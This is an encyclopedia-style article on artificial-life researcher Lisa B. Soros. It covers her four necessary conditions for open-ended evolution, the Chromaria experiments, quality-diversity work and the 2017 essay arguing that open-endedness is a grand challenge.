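# Lisa B. Soros: artificial-life researcher and co-author of the case for open-endedness as a grand challenge

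## Artificial life and the start of Soros's research, to 2013

Lisa B. Soros is a computer scientist who studies open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new, and usually more complex, forms. She earned her doctorate at the University of Central Florida in 2018 under Kenneth Stanley. Researchers know her mainly for the four conditions that she and Stanley proposed as necessary for open-ended evolution, and for Chromaria, the artificial world they built to test them. With Stanley and Joel Lehman, she also wrote a 2017 essay that presents open-endedness, in evolution or any other process, as a grand challenge. She has served two full terms on the board of the International Society for Artificial Life (ISAL), which runs the field's main conference.

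### Artificial life and evolution without an end

Artificial life is the study of life and lifelike processes by building them in software, machines or chemistry. Researchers do this partly because biologists have only one example of life, which makes it hard to tell which features any living system must have and which are accidents of Earth's history. A world built from scratch can serve as a second example.

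Much of this building relies on evolutionary algorithms, programs that improve or vary candidate designs by repeatedly copying, mutating and selecting them. For example, an engineer who wants a walking robot might start with a population of random controllers, score each one by how far its robot gets before falling over, copy the best with small random changes, and repeat. The scoring rule is called the fitness function. The run ends when the robot walks or the scores stop rising.

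*Open-Ended Evolution*, a report by Taylor, Bedau and colleagues on a 2015 workshop in York, loosely describes an open-ended system as one that can continually produce new organisms and does not settle into a state where nothing fundamentally new happens. Evolution on Earth has gone on for several billion years without reaching such a state. Some definitions also require rising complexity. According to the report, the field has little agreement on exact definitions or measures, even though the concept goes back to the first digital evolution experiments in the 1950s.

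In *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros and Stanley (2014) used the simplest available definition. They followed Russell Standish, who in 2003 treated the continual production of novelty as central. They argued that increasing complexity would follow, because a process that never ends will use up everything possible at one level of complexity and have to move on to the next. This argument requires the possibilities at each level to be finite, and it gives no estimate of how long the move would take. The philosopher Mark Bedau and his colleagues had proposed a stricter definition, the continual production of *adaptive* forms, under which a new trait counts only if it helps its bearer.

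### The earlier worlds

Tierra, which Thomas Ray described in 1992, was one of the first artificial worlds. Its creatures are machine-code programs that copy themselves in a computer's memory and compete for processor time. Ray gave them no other task. In several runs parasites appeared, then programs immune to them, and the cycle repeated in a basic evolutionary arms race. Avida, a platform that Tierra inspired, instead gives programs more processor time if they can perform various computations. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues used it to show that complex behaviours can evolve from simpler ones.

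In PolyWorld (1994), Larry Yaeger put agents with bodies and small neural networks for brains on a two-dimensional plane, where they forage and fight. Flocking emerged, although he had not programmed it. Alastair Channon independently conceived a similar world, Geb, on a grid whose opposite edges join. Channon wrote no fitness function, so a creature's success in Geb depends on the other creatures around it.

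All of these systems produced something their makers had not put in by hand, but then seemed to run out of new things. Lehman and Stanley (2011) reviewed the record in *Abandoning Objectives* and noted that Tierra and its relatives struggle to keep producing novelty, and that innovation in PolyWorld appears to slow. Geb does not fit this pattern neatly, because it passed a test that Bedau and his colleagues had designed to detect open-endedness.

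The test uses activity statistics. An experimenter chooses a kind of component to follow, typically genes or genotypes, and keeps a running total of how long each one persists in the population. Persistence stands for adaptive success, on the reasoning that natural selection removes components that don't help. ISAL's encyclopedia of artificial life lists the measures as novelty, diversity and total evolutionary activity. If new components keep arriving and accumulated success keeps growing, the system is classed as "unbounded". As of 2014, Geb was the only artificial-life system to have qualified.

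Few people concluded that Channon had matched nature, and according to Soros and Stanley, no scientist had suggested that any existing system did. One dispute is whether a gene's persistence shows that it is beneficial, since it might also last because nothing happens to remove it. Another is whether unbounded adaptation, if the test does detect it, amounts to the explosion of complexity that people see in life on Earth. Taylor and colleagues report a further objection from David Ackley of the University of New Mexico, that the experimenter must decide beforehand which components to count, so the statistics will miss major transitions, in which individuals combine into a new kind of individual, as cells did when they formed bodies. Ackley considered such transitions the most important part of open-ended evolution.

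Channon defended the statistics at York but conceded that the behaviours in Geb become harder to make out by eye as a run goes on. This seems to me the most telling difficulty, because a system can pass the test while nobody, including its maker, can say what its creatures have learned to do.

### Stanley's group and the search for novelty

Stanley directed the Evolutionary Complexity Research Group at the University of Central Florida in Orlando, where he and his students mostly evolved artificial neural networks. According to his profile at O'Reilly, the technology publisher, he is an inventor of the methods NEAT, HyperNEAT and novelty search. NEAT starts with a population of very small networks and adds neurons and connections over the generations, while shielding new structures from competition until they have time to improve. Simple behaviours therefore tend to appear before complicated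 ones.

The group's most distinctive idea was a distrust of goals. This idea came partly from Picbreeder, a website Stanley created in 2007 where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. Further breeding turned a picture that looked like a pair of alien eyes into one that looked like a car. Stanley noticed that nearly every interesting picture on the site had ancestors that looked like something else, so a visitor who set out to breed a car would have discarded the eyes.

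Lehman and Stanley illustrated the same point with a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull. To get your fingers out, you first have to push them together, which seems to make things worse. A fitness function that rewards only visible progress will never favour the push. Researchers call such a problem deceptive. Lehman and Stanley also drew on the view, which they acknowledged was controversial, that selection is not the main cause of biological complexity. Stephen Jay Gould had argued that life has a minimum complexity, that of the simplest cell able to reproduce, and that random drift away from this minimum is enough to raise the maximum.

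Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley first described in 2008, is an evolutionary algorithm that takes the distrust to its limit. It selects candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones and ignores progress towards a goal. In their standard demonstration, a simulated robot moves through a maze. Six sensors measure the distance to the nearest walls, four register the direction of the goal, and a neural network turns these readings into steering and speed. Several dead ends run close to the goal, so a robot stuck in one can still score well on distance to the goal.

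The procedure goes as follows:

1. Each network in the population drives a robot for a fixed time, and the program records only where the robot ends up.
2. The program compares that end point with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier robots that were unusual in their day.
3. It calculates the average distance to the *k* nearest of these points, ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where x is the new robot's behaviour, μᵢ is its i-th nearest neighbour and the experimenter chooses k. In the maze, dist is the squared distance between two end points.
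4. A robot whose score exceeds a threshold enters the archive.
5. The networks with the highest scores reproduce, with mutations, and the cycle begins again.

With k = 3, a robot that stops in a crowded corner, with neighbours at squared distances of 1, 2 and 3, scores 2. One that stops in an empty corridor, with neighbours at 40, 50 and 60, scores 50 and reproduces, even if the corridor leads away from the goal. Once many robots have stopped in the corridor, stopping there also scores low, and robots that stop elsewhere gain the advantage. The program checks whether a robot has reached the goal only to know when to stop.

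To compare this with ordinary selection, Lehman and Stanley ran the same NEAT algorithm with the same settings and changed only the reward. They also tried selecting at random. These are the shares of runs that produced a robot able to reach the goal:

| Maze | Novelty search | Fitness (closeness to goal) | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
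| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

On the medium maze, novelty search was about three times as fast as pursuing the goal directly, needing 18,274 trials on average against 56,334. The result on the hard maze is the striking one, because pursuing the goal there did no better than chance.

Novelty search still depends on human judgement, because somebody has to decide what counts as a behaviour. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot by its distance from the goal instead of its position, success on the hard maze fell to 11 runs in 40, because robots in different places looked identical if they were equally far from the goal. Coarser descriptions did much less harm as long as they distinguished distant places. The worst one they tried divided the maze into a four-by-four grid, and novelty search then took about three times as long but still solved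 a maze that fitness-based search usually could not.

### Why a minimal criterion

The method breaks down in the bottom row of the table, where two outer walls are gone and a robot can drive off into the empty space around the maze. Each slightly different heading then earns a reward for ending at a new point, even though the robot has learned nothing about corridors. In the closed maze, the easiest way to reach new points was to get better at avoiding walls, but here it was to wander outside. Fitness-based search did no better (the difference between five and two successes in a hundred is not significant), so going back to rewarding progress toward a goal did not solve the problem.

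Lehman and Stanley had already proposed a remedy in *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010). They observed that all successful organisms, however different, survive and reproduce, so natural evolution can be seen as finding many ways to meet the same basic requirement. They therefore added a minimal criterion to novelty search, a pass-or-fail test that an individual must meet before it may reproduce. In a maze with missing walls, for example, robots that end up outside could be barred from reproducing. Novel endpoints outside would then go unrewarded, so the search would have to find novelty inside the maze.

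A minimal criterion differs from a fitness function in that it treats all individuals that pass alike, rather than ranking them and favouring the best. A robot that barely qualifies can therefore still have remarkable descendants. In two maze experiments, novelty search with a minimal criterion produced solutions more consistently than either novelty search alone or fitness-based search. Two mazes are limited evidence, however, and the experimenter must also choose the criterion well. Soros and Stanley later warned that too easy a criterion lets in uninteresting results and too demanding a one restricts the search. They also made the criterion the first of their four conditions for open-ended evolution.

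Soros's experiments used two more of the group's tools. A compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) is a small evolved network that takes the coordinates of a point and returns a value, such as a colour. Applied to every point of an image, it produces patterns with symmetry and exact or varied repetition. HyperNEAT uses a CPPN to set the connection strengths of a much larger neural network from the positions of its neurons, so that evolution can work on a compact description instead of adjusting each connection. Each creature in Chromaria has one CPPN for its body and another for its brain, which can have up to 30,448 connections.

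### Soros's first work

Soros dates her work on open-ended evolution and open-endedness to 2012, in a candidate statement that ISAL (2025) published for its board election. Her earliest paper listed in the computer-science bibliography dblp (*Lisa B. Soros*) is on a different subject. She wrote it with Avelino Gonzalez for the May 2013 FLAIRS conference, a Florida meeting on artificial intelligence.

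Soros and Gonzalez (2013), in *A Framework For The Qualitative Comparison Of Diverse Developmental Agents*, dealt with artificial agents that learn general skills by interacting with their surroundings, somewhat as a child does, instead of training for one task. The usual way to judge an agent is by its score on a task. That works poorly when flexibility is the whole point, and it gives no means of comparing two agents that live in different domains. Soros and Gonzalez proposed describing each agent by four properties:

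- how much humans were involved in its design
- how long its developmental period lasts
- how far its architecture supports the acquisition of new behaviours
- how many dimensions of input it can tolerate

They applied the scheme to existing systems in three case studies and reported that it allowed cross-domain comparisons that the usual numerical measures would not have provided. They offered it as a complement to those measures. A qualitative description like this cannot by itself show that one agent is better than another.

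The four-page paper addresses how to assess a system whose value lies in what it might later do, when every available score is specific to a particular task. This problem is closely related to one in research on open-ended evolution, though the paper is not part of that research. Soros's first publication on open-ended evolution, the Chromaria paper with Stanley, followed in 2014.

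## Doctoral work, 2014 to 2018: four conditions for open-ended evolution

By 2014 researchers had several artificial worlds and a statistical test for open-endedness, but little theory about what a world needs to be open-ended. Soros and Stanley proposed such a theory in the Chromaria paper, which won a best-poster award at that year's ALIFE conference. They listed four conditions that evolution on Earth satisfies and hypothesised that any other open-ended world would have to satisfy them too, however different it was from Earth.

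### The four conditions

The list takes for granted a system in which evolution works at all, with a good genetic code, enough room to try out every individual and something to start from. Beyond that, it requires the following:

1. Individuals must meet a nontrivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce. On Earth, an organism has to build and maintain a working reproductive system. Lineages that lose this ability die out, so life cannot decay into something trivial.
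2. New individuals must create new ways of meeting the criterion. Giraffes could not have evolved before there were trees. Evolution has to supply such openings itself, because no human designer could write an endless ladder of tasks.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world, as giraffes do when they head for the trees. Otherwise the designer has to assign each one its place, which would mean foreseeing opportunities that do not exist yet.
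4. The size and complexity of individuals must be unbounded in principle. Any real world runs out of space eventually, but the way the system represents its individuals should not be what stops them growing.

The first condition implies that the individual that starts the process must already meet the criterion. Otherwise, nothing can reproduce and the experiment ends at once. Evolutionary algorithms often start from a random population, which may contain no such individual, so finding one is a separate problem, much as the origin of the first cell is in biology.

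Soros and Stanley deliberately left fitness off their list of conditions. They argued that nobody knows in advance which discoveries will lead to further ones, so any ranking of individuals risks closing off a promising path. They accepted that fitness matters in nature but treated it as a by-product of the need to reproduce.

Some researchers who build artificial worlds still rank the creatures in them. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) describes an experiment in Lenia, a continuous relative of Conway's Game of Life. The experimenters ranked creatures against one another on several measures at once so that the search would explore different trade-offs. They obtained a diverse population and suggested that the method may sustain innovation, but whether a ranked population would keep innovating is the point in dispute.

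Soros and Stanley called their four conditions necessary and left open whether they are sufficient. This is a strong claim, because a single open-ended world that lacked one of the conditions would refute it. *Chromaria*, an entry in ISAL's encyclopedia of artificial life, contains the milder claim that open-ended evolution is *easier* to achieve with a minimal criterion than on a complex fitness landscape.

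### How Chromaria works

Soros and Stanley deliberately made Chromaria unlike Earth. It is a flat white world with a coloured border, and its creatures do not hunt one another or build their own offspring. Each creature's only task is to find a spot whose colours resemble its own and plant itself there.

A creature's body is a small picture. One CPPN takes an angle and returns how far the body extends in that direction, then takes each point inside the outline and returns a colour. The creature has a grid of 100 colour sensors at its front edge, half of them under the body and half ahead of it, and a compass that registers its heading. A second CPPN encodes the brain, which turns these readings into four signals: turn left, turn right, speed and plant.

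In the 2014 version, every creature starts at the centre of the world and has at most 200 time steps. At each step the sensors update, and the brain either moves the creature or, if the planting signal is strong enough, stops it permanently. A creature can try to plant only once. The program removes it if the ground under its sensors does not match the colour of its body, or if it has hardly moved from its starting point. Otherwise, its body stays on the ground for the rest of the run and it becomes a parent.

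Chromaria provides new opportunities through these bodies. At first, creatures can plant successfully only at the border. A creature that plants there adds its colours to the ground, and a later creature with similar colours can plant on top of it.

To decide whether colours match, the program sorts every pixel of the body into one of eight bins (black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan or magenta) and does the same for the ground that the sensors cover. It then adds up the differences between the shares:

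D = Σ |bᵢ − gᵢ|

Here bᵢ is colour i's share of the body and gᵢ is its share of the ground. Planting succeeds if D is less than 1. Suppose a creature is 70% red and 30% black, and the ground is 45% red, 30% black and 25% white. The red and white shares each differ by 0.25 and the black shares are equal, so D is 0.5 and the creature can plant.

This limit of 1 admits any creature that has more than half its colouring in common with the ground. The colour shares of the creature and of the ground each add up to 1, so D can never exceed 2, its value for an all-red creature on all-blue ground. Soros and Stanley describe the limit as a difference of 12.5%, because there are eight colours and 1 is an eighth of 8, but that makes it sound stricter than it is.

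Successful planters enter a queue of up to 100 parents, who take turns producing one offspring each. Once the queue is full, each newcomer displaces the oldest parent, whose body remains on the ground. The program never compares one parent with another, but some competition still arises because a family whose offspring plant reliably will come to fill more of the queue.

To get a first creature that could already plant, Soros and Stanley bred the starting bodies by hand, then used novelty search to find a brain that enabled each one to plant.

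Chromaria meets the fourth condition loosely. The CPPNs can keep growing, but the number of connections in the brain is capped, and the body is an image that extends at most about 50 pixels from its centre. Soros and Stanley thought the brain was large enough for complexity to increase significantly during a run.

### The experiment with blinded creatures

The 2014 paper tests one of the conditions, that new individuals create new opportunities. In the control runs, creatures could not sense one another. Whether a creature may plant depends on what its sensors register, so planted bodies no longer counted as ground, and creatures had only the original border and white background to match for the whole run.

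Soros and Stanley used two worlds, one with a magenta and blue border and one with a cyan and blue border. In each world they did five runs with normal creatures and five with blinded ones, each lasting 50,000 reproductions. They recorded each creature's position ten times during its life and calculated the variance. The average variance in the cyan world was 1,272.9 for normal creatures and 379.8 for blinded ones, and in the magenta world it was 1,579.4 for normal creatures and 625.3 for blinded ones. Both differences are statistically significant.

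Pictures of the worlds also show the contrast. In every normal run, the planted creatures spread inwards from the border and formed groups with their own colours and habits. This happened in none of the blinded runs. In the magenta world, mostly black creatures, a kind absent at the start, tended to form a ring around the middle. Soros and Stanley left open why the ring formed.

The effect is large but not very surprising, and they acknowledged that the outcome "makes sense". A creature that can plant only on the original scenery has little to gain by going elsewhere, so blinding was almost bound to narrow the range of paths. The variance also measures how widely creatures spread, not whether they keep doing new things, so a population that scattered early and then stopped changing could score just as well.

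### Tightening, loosening and removing the criterion

In 2016 Soros, Nick Cheney (then at Cornell University) and Stanley examined the minimal criterion itself in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*. They had changed Chromaria slightly by then, so that offspring started life where their parent had planted, those that planted joined the back of the queue, and any attempt to plant during the first 25 time steps failed.

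Each of the 50 runs began from the same creature and lasted 350,000 reproductions, which took five to seven days. To measure variety, Soros and colleagues divided the possible body colourings into 216 bins and counted how many the parents occupied at some point in a run. They also counted how many separate clusters of neighbouring bins the parents occupied at any one time.

| Criterion | Match required | Runs | Colour bins filled, of 216 | Separate clusters at a time |
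|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 10 | 51 | 1.34 |
| Moderate (as in 2014) | 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | 2.24 |
| Forgiving | 75% | 10 | 216 | 8.59 |
| None | none | 10 | 216 | 12.16 |

The world barely changed under the strict criterion, although creatures did evolve habits such as turning left at an edge between magenta and blue and then planting at a patch of white. Under the moderate criterion, the ground became so intricate that some creatures ignored its colours and steered by compass. The forgiving criterion produced the widest range of behaviours. The share of creatures that planted successfully rose steadily and roughly doubled under all three criteria.

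Without a minimal criterion, every creature had an offspring whatever it did. The bodies were as colourful as possible, but crashing into walls became common, and in all ten runs the creatures eventually stopped trying to plant. After that, no new bodies appeared on the ground, so the visible world stopped changing. Soros and colleagues wrote that the result "confirms the hypothesis" that a minimal criterion is necessary.

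"Confirms" is too strong. When creatures that never try to plant have as many offspring as those that do, selection doesn't remove the mutations that destroy planting, so the behaviour tends to decay. A measure of planting was therefore likely to collapse whatever else happened. The parents' colours, meanwhile, stayed more scattered than at any other setting. The control also dropped the rule about the first 25 time steps, so it changed more than the colour test.

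Soros and colleagues answered the point about colours by arguing that a system this close to chaos may explore widely and still lack the cohesion that distinguishes evolution from random search. That is reasonable, but the verdict then depends on which novelties count as interesting. The definition that Soros and Stanley adopted in 2014, the continual production of novelty, does not settle that.

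The 2016 paper gives its colour-matching settings as percentages, and converting them to limits on D as in the 2014 work is an inference. On that conversion, a 95% match means that D must be below 0.4, which would reject the red and black creature in the example above. The forgiving setting, a 75% match, means that D must be below 2, the highest value possible, so it would reject only creatures with no colour at all in common with the ground. If the conversion is right, colour matching did very little in the forgiving runs, and planting persisted mainly because of the requirement to wait 25 steps and then ask.

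The bin count also cannot exceed 216, so once a run has filled every bin, the count cannot show whether novelty would have continued.

The experiment better supports a more modest conclusion, that strictness matters a great deal. Lowering the required match from 95% to 87.5% more than tripled the number of bins filled. Soros and colleagues pointed out that most artificial worlds contain a minimal criterion that nobody set deliberately. In PolyWorld, for example, creatures have to survive long enough to mate, and fighting makes that harder. Adding a new danger to such a world also tightens its criterion, perhaps enough to keep evolution from progressing.

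### The dissertation and the rival requirements

*Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, 2018) presents the conditions and Chromaria together with experiments designed to validate the conditions. In the abstract, Soros describes the work as the first systematic test of a framework for open-ended evolution in an artificial world, but she does not specify there which conditions she tested. The two conference papers cover the minimal criterion and the need for new opportunities, but neither tests whether creatures must choose their own interactions or whether their complexity must be free to grow.

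Experiments in Chromaria alone could not show that a condition is necessary in every possible world. There is also no artificial world that researchers agree is open-ended, and Soros and Stanley claimed only "initial hints" of open-ended dynamics for Chromaria. Removing a condition from Chromaria therefore shows that a limited world becomes more limited, which is weaker evidence than seeing open-ended evolution stop.

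Soros and Stanley expected others to propose further conditions, such as explicit competition, and replied in advance that anyone could state such a condition and check it in the same way. Tim Taylor, the lead author of the York workshop report, soon produced a list of his own. Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, named five requirements and claimed that they are sufficient as well as necessary:

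- individuals robust enough to survive and reproduce
- a medium that allows a practically unlimited diversity of individuals and interactions
- individuals that can produce offspring more complex than themselves
- mutations that often lead from one viable individual to another
- a drive that keeps evolution going

Taylor argued from the biological and artificial-life literature and ran no experiment. His list overlaps with the four conditions in several places. He too wanted room for complexity to grow, and he thought much of the drive comes from organisms changing the conditions others live in.

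The lists differ on selection. Taylor held that there can be no drive without selection pressure, for instance from competition over a limited resource, while Soros and Stanley deliberately left explicit competition out of Chromaria. But a minimal criterion is itself a kind of selection, so this difference is smaller than it looks. The lists differ more seriously on what can evolve. Taylor thought it too restrictive to let organisms evolve only better ways of processing information, since some of the most remarkable events in the history of life involved new senses and new ways of acting, whereas every creature in Chromaria has the same kinds of sensors and the same four outputs.

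Taylor and colleagues report a different objection, raised at the York workshop by Nathaniel Virgo of the Earth-Life Science Institute in Japan. He argued that coevolution, in which individuals or populations change the conditions of success for one another, might not be necessary. A much larger and richer space of possible organisms might be enough, together with bigger populations, weaker selection and more computer time. If he is right, the giraffe's dependence on trees shows only how evolution happened to proceed on Earth, not what it requires. The experiment with blinded creatures does not rule this out, because Chromaria's bare scenery gave them so little to discover apart from one another.

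Participants at York also concluded that there are several kinds of open-ended evolution, and that a mechanism could be necessary for one kind but not for another. A single list of conditions may therefore not fit them all. The matter was still unsettled in 2024, when *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) reported considerable consensus on the observable signs of open-ended evolution but less on what produces them.

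### From conditions to algorithms and definitions

Brant and Stanley (2017) used the minimal criterion outside Chromaria in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, evolving a population of mazes alongside a population of agents that had to find their way through them. Each population had its own minimal criterion. Unlike novelty search, the method needed no definition of behaviour and no archive. A single run produced a wide variety of increasingly complex mazes, along with agents that could solve them.

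The mazes give the agents new opportunities, as planted bodies do in Chromaria. But mazes cannot choose their interactions, so half of the system does not meet the requirement that individuals do so. Brant and Stanley presented the method as a step towards open-ended algorithms and did not claim to have reached one. If a system of this kind proved open-ended, the requirement that individuals choose their interactions would have to be loosened or dropped.

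Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, moved further from the original setting. They work at Google DeepMind and wanted a definition that covers any system, whether or not it evolves. In their account a system produces a series of artifacts, which might be organisms, aircraft designs or strategies for a game, and an observer tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two requirements:

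- It is novel. For any t and any later T, there is a still later artifact T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- It is learnable. For any t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

Suppose someone who has studied ten aircraft designs predicts the twentieth with an error of 5. Novelty means that the same person would predict some later design, perhaps the fiftieth, with an error above 5. Learnability means that after studying fifteen designs, the person would predict the twentieth with an error below 5. A television showing random noise lacks novelty, because once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise, later images are no harder to predict. A television switched arbitrarily between unrelated channels lacks learnability, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

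Hughes and colleagues say their definition formalises Soros's remark that an open-ended system surprises its observers "in a way that makes sense in retrospect". Comparing it with the four conditions, they see learnability as a generalisation of the minimal criterion, and novelty as the counterpart of new opportunities and unlimited complexity. They match the rule that individuals make their own choices with a rule that the observer may not interfere.

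The comparison is loose, because Soros and Stanley tried to state what a builder has to put into a world, whereas the definition is a test of what comes out. The definition does address the problem that the 2016 control runs exposed, since a world can be full of variety and still offer an observer nothing to learn. Its drawback is that the answer depends on who is watching and for how long. Hughes and colleagues accept this and allow a system to be open-ended over a limited period. Their example is AdA, a DeepMind agent that learns to solve an expanding range of tasks in a simulated world. They count it as open-ended for about a month of training, until the novelty levels off.

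## Quality diversity and the 2017 essay on open-endedness as a grand challenge

Alongside Chromaria, Soros worked on quality diversity, a more practical line of research led by Justin Pugh, another of Stanley's doctoral students. Novelty search can find many ways for a robot to walk but isn't designed to improve any of them, while fitness-based search improves one way of walking and discards the rest. Quality diversity algorithms search for many different solutions and the best version of each in a single run.

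### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, described one of the first such algorithms, MAP-Elites. The user chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features of interest, such as its height and weight. Dividing each feature into intervals gives a grid, with one cell for tall, heavy robots, another for tall, light ones, and so on. The program then works as follows:

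1. It creates a batch of random designs, simulates each one and places it in the cell for its height and weight. If two designs land in the same cell, it keeps the faster.
2. It picks a filled cell at random and copies the design there with small random changes.
3. It measures the copy and finds the cell for the copy's own height and weight. If that cell is empty or holds a slower robot, the copy moves in. Otherwise the program discards it.
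4. It returns to the second step until time runs out.

A heavy robot that moves at 2 metres a second never competes with a light one that moves at 5. But a mutated copy of the light robot may be heavy and take over the heavy robot's cell, so an improvement in one part of the grid can come from a robot in another. Some cells may stay empty because no robot of that height and weight is physically possible.

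The finished grid is itself useful. Antoine Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites to collect many different gaits for a walking robot, which could then draw on them to adapt to damage.

Soros and Stanley had kept ranking out of Chromaria altogether. Quality diversity brings it back, but only among candidates of the same kind.

### When variety has nothing to do with quality

Pugh, Soros and colleagues (2015) introduced the term "quality diversity" in *Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity* and built a maze for comparing quality diversity algorithms. They call a kind of variety "aligned" with quality if the search for new behaviours also tends to lead to better ones. In practice, people often want variety that is not aligned. For example, someone might want walking robots with different numbers of legs, but adding legs does not in itself make a robot walk better. In their first maze,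 which was fairly easy, unaligned variety often slowed the search down.

Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, asked whether the algorithms would stop working altogether on harder problems. They added two much larger mazes, each with several routes to the goal and several dead ends that pass close to it. They described each robot's behaviour in two ways:

- **End point:** where the robot finishes. This is aligned with quality, because a search that keeps finding new end points should eventually find the goal.
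- **Heading:** whether the robot mostly faced north, east, south or west during each fifth of its run. This gives 4⁵ = 1,024 possible patterns. It is unaligned, because robots can show every one of them without reaching the goal.

The task was always to collect good robots with as many different heading patterns as possible. To score a run, Pugh and colleagues took the best robot found for each pattern and added up the results:

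QD-score = Σ Qᵢ

Here Qᵢ is the quality of the best robot with pattern i. It is zero if the run found no robot with that pattern, and at most 1,000, for a robot that reaches the goal. A run that found only three patterns, with best robots with qualities of 1,000, 600 and 200, would score 1,800. Quality depends on the distance a robot would still have to drive to the goal, but the algorithms could use only the straight-line distance, which dead ends make misleading.

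They ran each of 15 methods 20 times in each of the three mazes, for 900 runs in all. Five methods rewarded variety of headings, five rewarded variety of end points, four combined the two, and one pursued only the goal.

Every method found solutions in the small maze, and some that rewarded only headings came close to the maximum score. Three MAP-Elites runs found all 1,024 heading patterns there, but many of the robots were just driving around inside the dead end near the start.

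In the two large mazes, all five methods that rewarded only headings made less progress towards solving the maze than the method that simply pursued the goal. In the hardest maze, four of the five never found a solution, and the fifth found two in 20 runs. Every method that rewarded end points, alone or in combination, did better than pursuing the goal. In the hardest maze, rewarding end points gave a higher QD-score than rewarding headings, although the score counts variety of headings. Robots that never leave a dead end add little to the score, even if their headings vary widely.

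The remedy was to reward both kinds of variety at once. The best combined method favoured robots with new end points, robots with new heading patterns, and robots that outperformed others with similar headings. It was among the top scorers in all three mazes. Pugh, Soros and Stanley presented the same remedy in a 2016 conference paper, *Searching For Quality Diversity When Diversity Is Unaligned With Quality*.

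It is obvious in a maze which kind of variety leads to the goal, but finding such a kind may be most of the difficulty in other problems. Pugh and colleagues suggested testing a proposed kind by checking whether novelty search on it alone beats fitness-based search. They did not correct their statistics for the large number of comparisons, and they offered the results as signs of possible differences, not a definitive ranking.

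According to the paper's statement of contributions, Pugh led the work, while Soros helped conceive it and contributed to the design, programming and writing. Pugh went on to write a dissertation titled *Quality Diversity* (Pugh, 2019).

### Voxelbuild

Pugh and Soros also worked together on open-ended evolution. *Major Evolutionary Transitions in the Voxelbuild Virtual Sandbox Game* (Pugh, Soros and colleagues, 2017) introduced a world inspired by Minecraft, where agents evolve the ability to build structures out of blocks, with no limit on complexity and very few set objectives. dblp also lists a shorter paper on Voxelbuild from that year, with Soros as first author.

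The team reported major evolutionary transitions in at least some runs, using the term to mean periods of rapid innovation like the Cambrian explosion, when most of the main animal groups appeared. This definition is looser than David Ackley's, which requires individuals to combine.

A world like Voxelbuild is attractive because researchers can run it repeatedly and compare the runs that had a transition with those that did not. Nobody can restart life on Earth to see whether the Cambrian explosion would recur. The first experiments showed that transitions can happen in Voxelbuild, but their causes were left for later work.

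### The essay's argument

Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) wrote *Open-endedness* for readers outside the field, and O'Reilly published it in December 2017. They placed open-endedness alongside grand challenges such as curing cancer and unifying physics, and complained that almost nobody had heard of it. The essay is Soros's only documented work with Lehman, and dblp's list of her papers, which runs to July 2024, has none that they wrote together.

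The essay begins by comparing evolution on Earth to a single run of an algorithm that has kept producing new things for billions of years. Evolutionary algorithms usually run for a few days and then either converge on a solution or get stuck. Some machine-learning researchers had dismissed them as poor optimisers. Stanley and colleagues replied that evolution is worth copying because it produced all of nature, whether or not it optimises well.

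They then explained that even novelty search and quality diversity eventually run out of new things to find, because both explore a fixed set of possibilities. A maze has only so many places to go, and there are only so many ways to walk "before it just starts being silly". These algorithms lack a way to produce new problems as well as new solutions, whereas the trees in the giraffe example were both.

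New problems may not be enough for open-endedness, though. Stanley and colleagues imagined running minimal criterion coevolution, with its mazes and maze-solvers, for a billion years. It might produce mazes the size of the solar system and robots able to solve them, but they were not sure that this would count as open-endedness in the fullest sense. A bigger maze is a new problem but not a new kind of problem. The argument therefore needs some standard of what is interesting, and they conceded that any such standard may be partly subjective. For example, gears on a bicycle are an innovation only if there are hills that somebody wants to climb.

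The essay presents open-endedness as both a path to artificial intelligence and a part of it. It could be a path because evolution, an open-ended process, produced human intelligence. It is a part because people invent problems as well as solve them, and make art and music when there is no problem to solve. Definitions of intelligence as problem-solving leave this out. The second claim could be true even if the first were false. The first is also weaker than it sounds, because the history of life shows that an open-ended process can produce intelligence over a few billion years on a whole planet, but not that it can do so quickly.

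Stanley and colleagues nevertheless thought the challenge "eminently achievable". Their main reason was that a process can be much simpler than its products. The brain has trillions of connections, but the rules of the evolution that produced it might fit into a short program. They also saw no reason why nature should be the only open-ended system, just as birds are not the only things that can fly. They attributed the lack of progress partly to neglect and partly to the standard account of evolution. They argued that selection and competition explain well what has already happened, but that a programmer cannot work out from them what to write.

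This is a reason for hope but a weak basis for a forecast, because a short program can be very hard to find and may then need an enormous amount of computation to produce anything remarkable.

The essay ends by calling for working demonstrations, because in this field "an explanation is not enough". Stanley and colleagues warned newcomers not to mistake an interesting event for an explosion of complexity on nature's scale. They presented the four conditions only as an example of how people think about the problem. Stanley had already relaxed the third condition, allowing that individuals might not need to choose their interactions if each could interact with all the others and the computer could handle the load.

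### Could human values evolve?

A short passage on AI safety in the essay begins with value alignment, the problem of making sure that the objective function of a powerful AI mathematically captures human values. Stanley and colleagues wrote that if open-endedness is a workable path to AI, it is perhaps easier to understand which environmental conditions would encourage such values to evolve than to define the values mathematically. Their example was "an artificial world in which gentle cooperation naturally flourishes". They added that open-endedness had produced human values.

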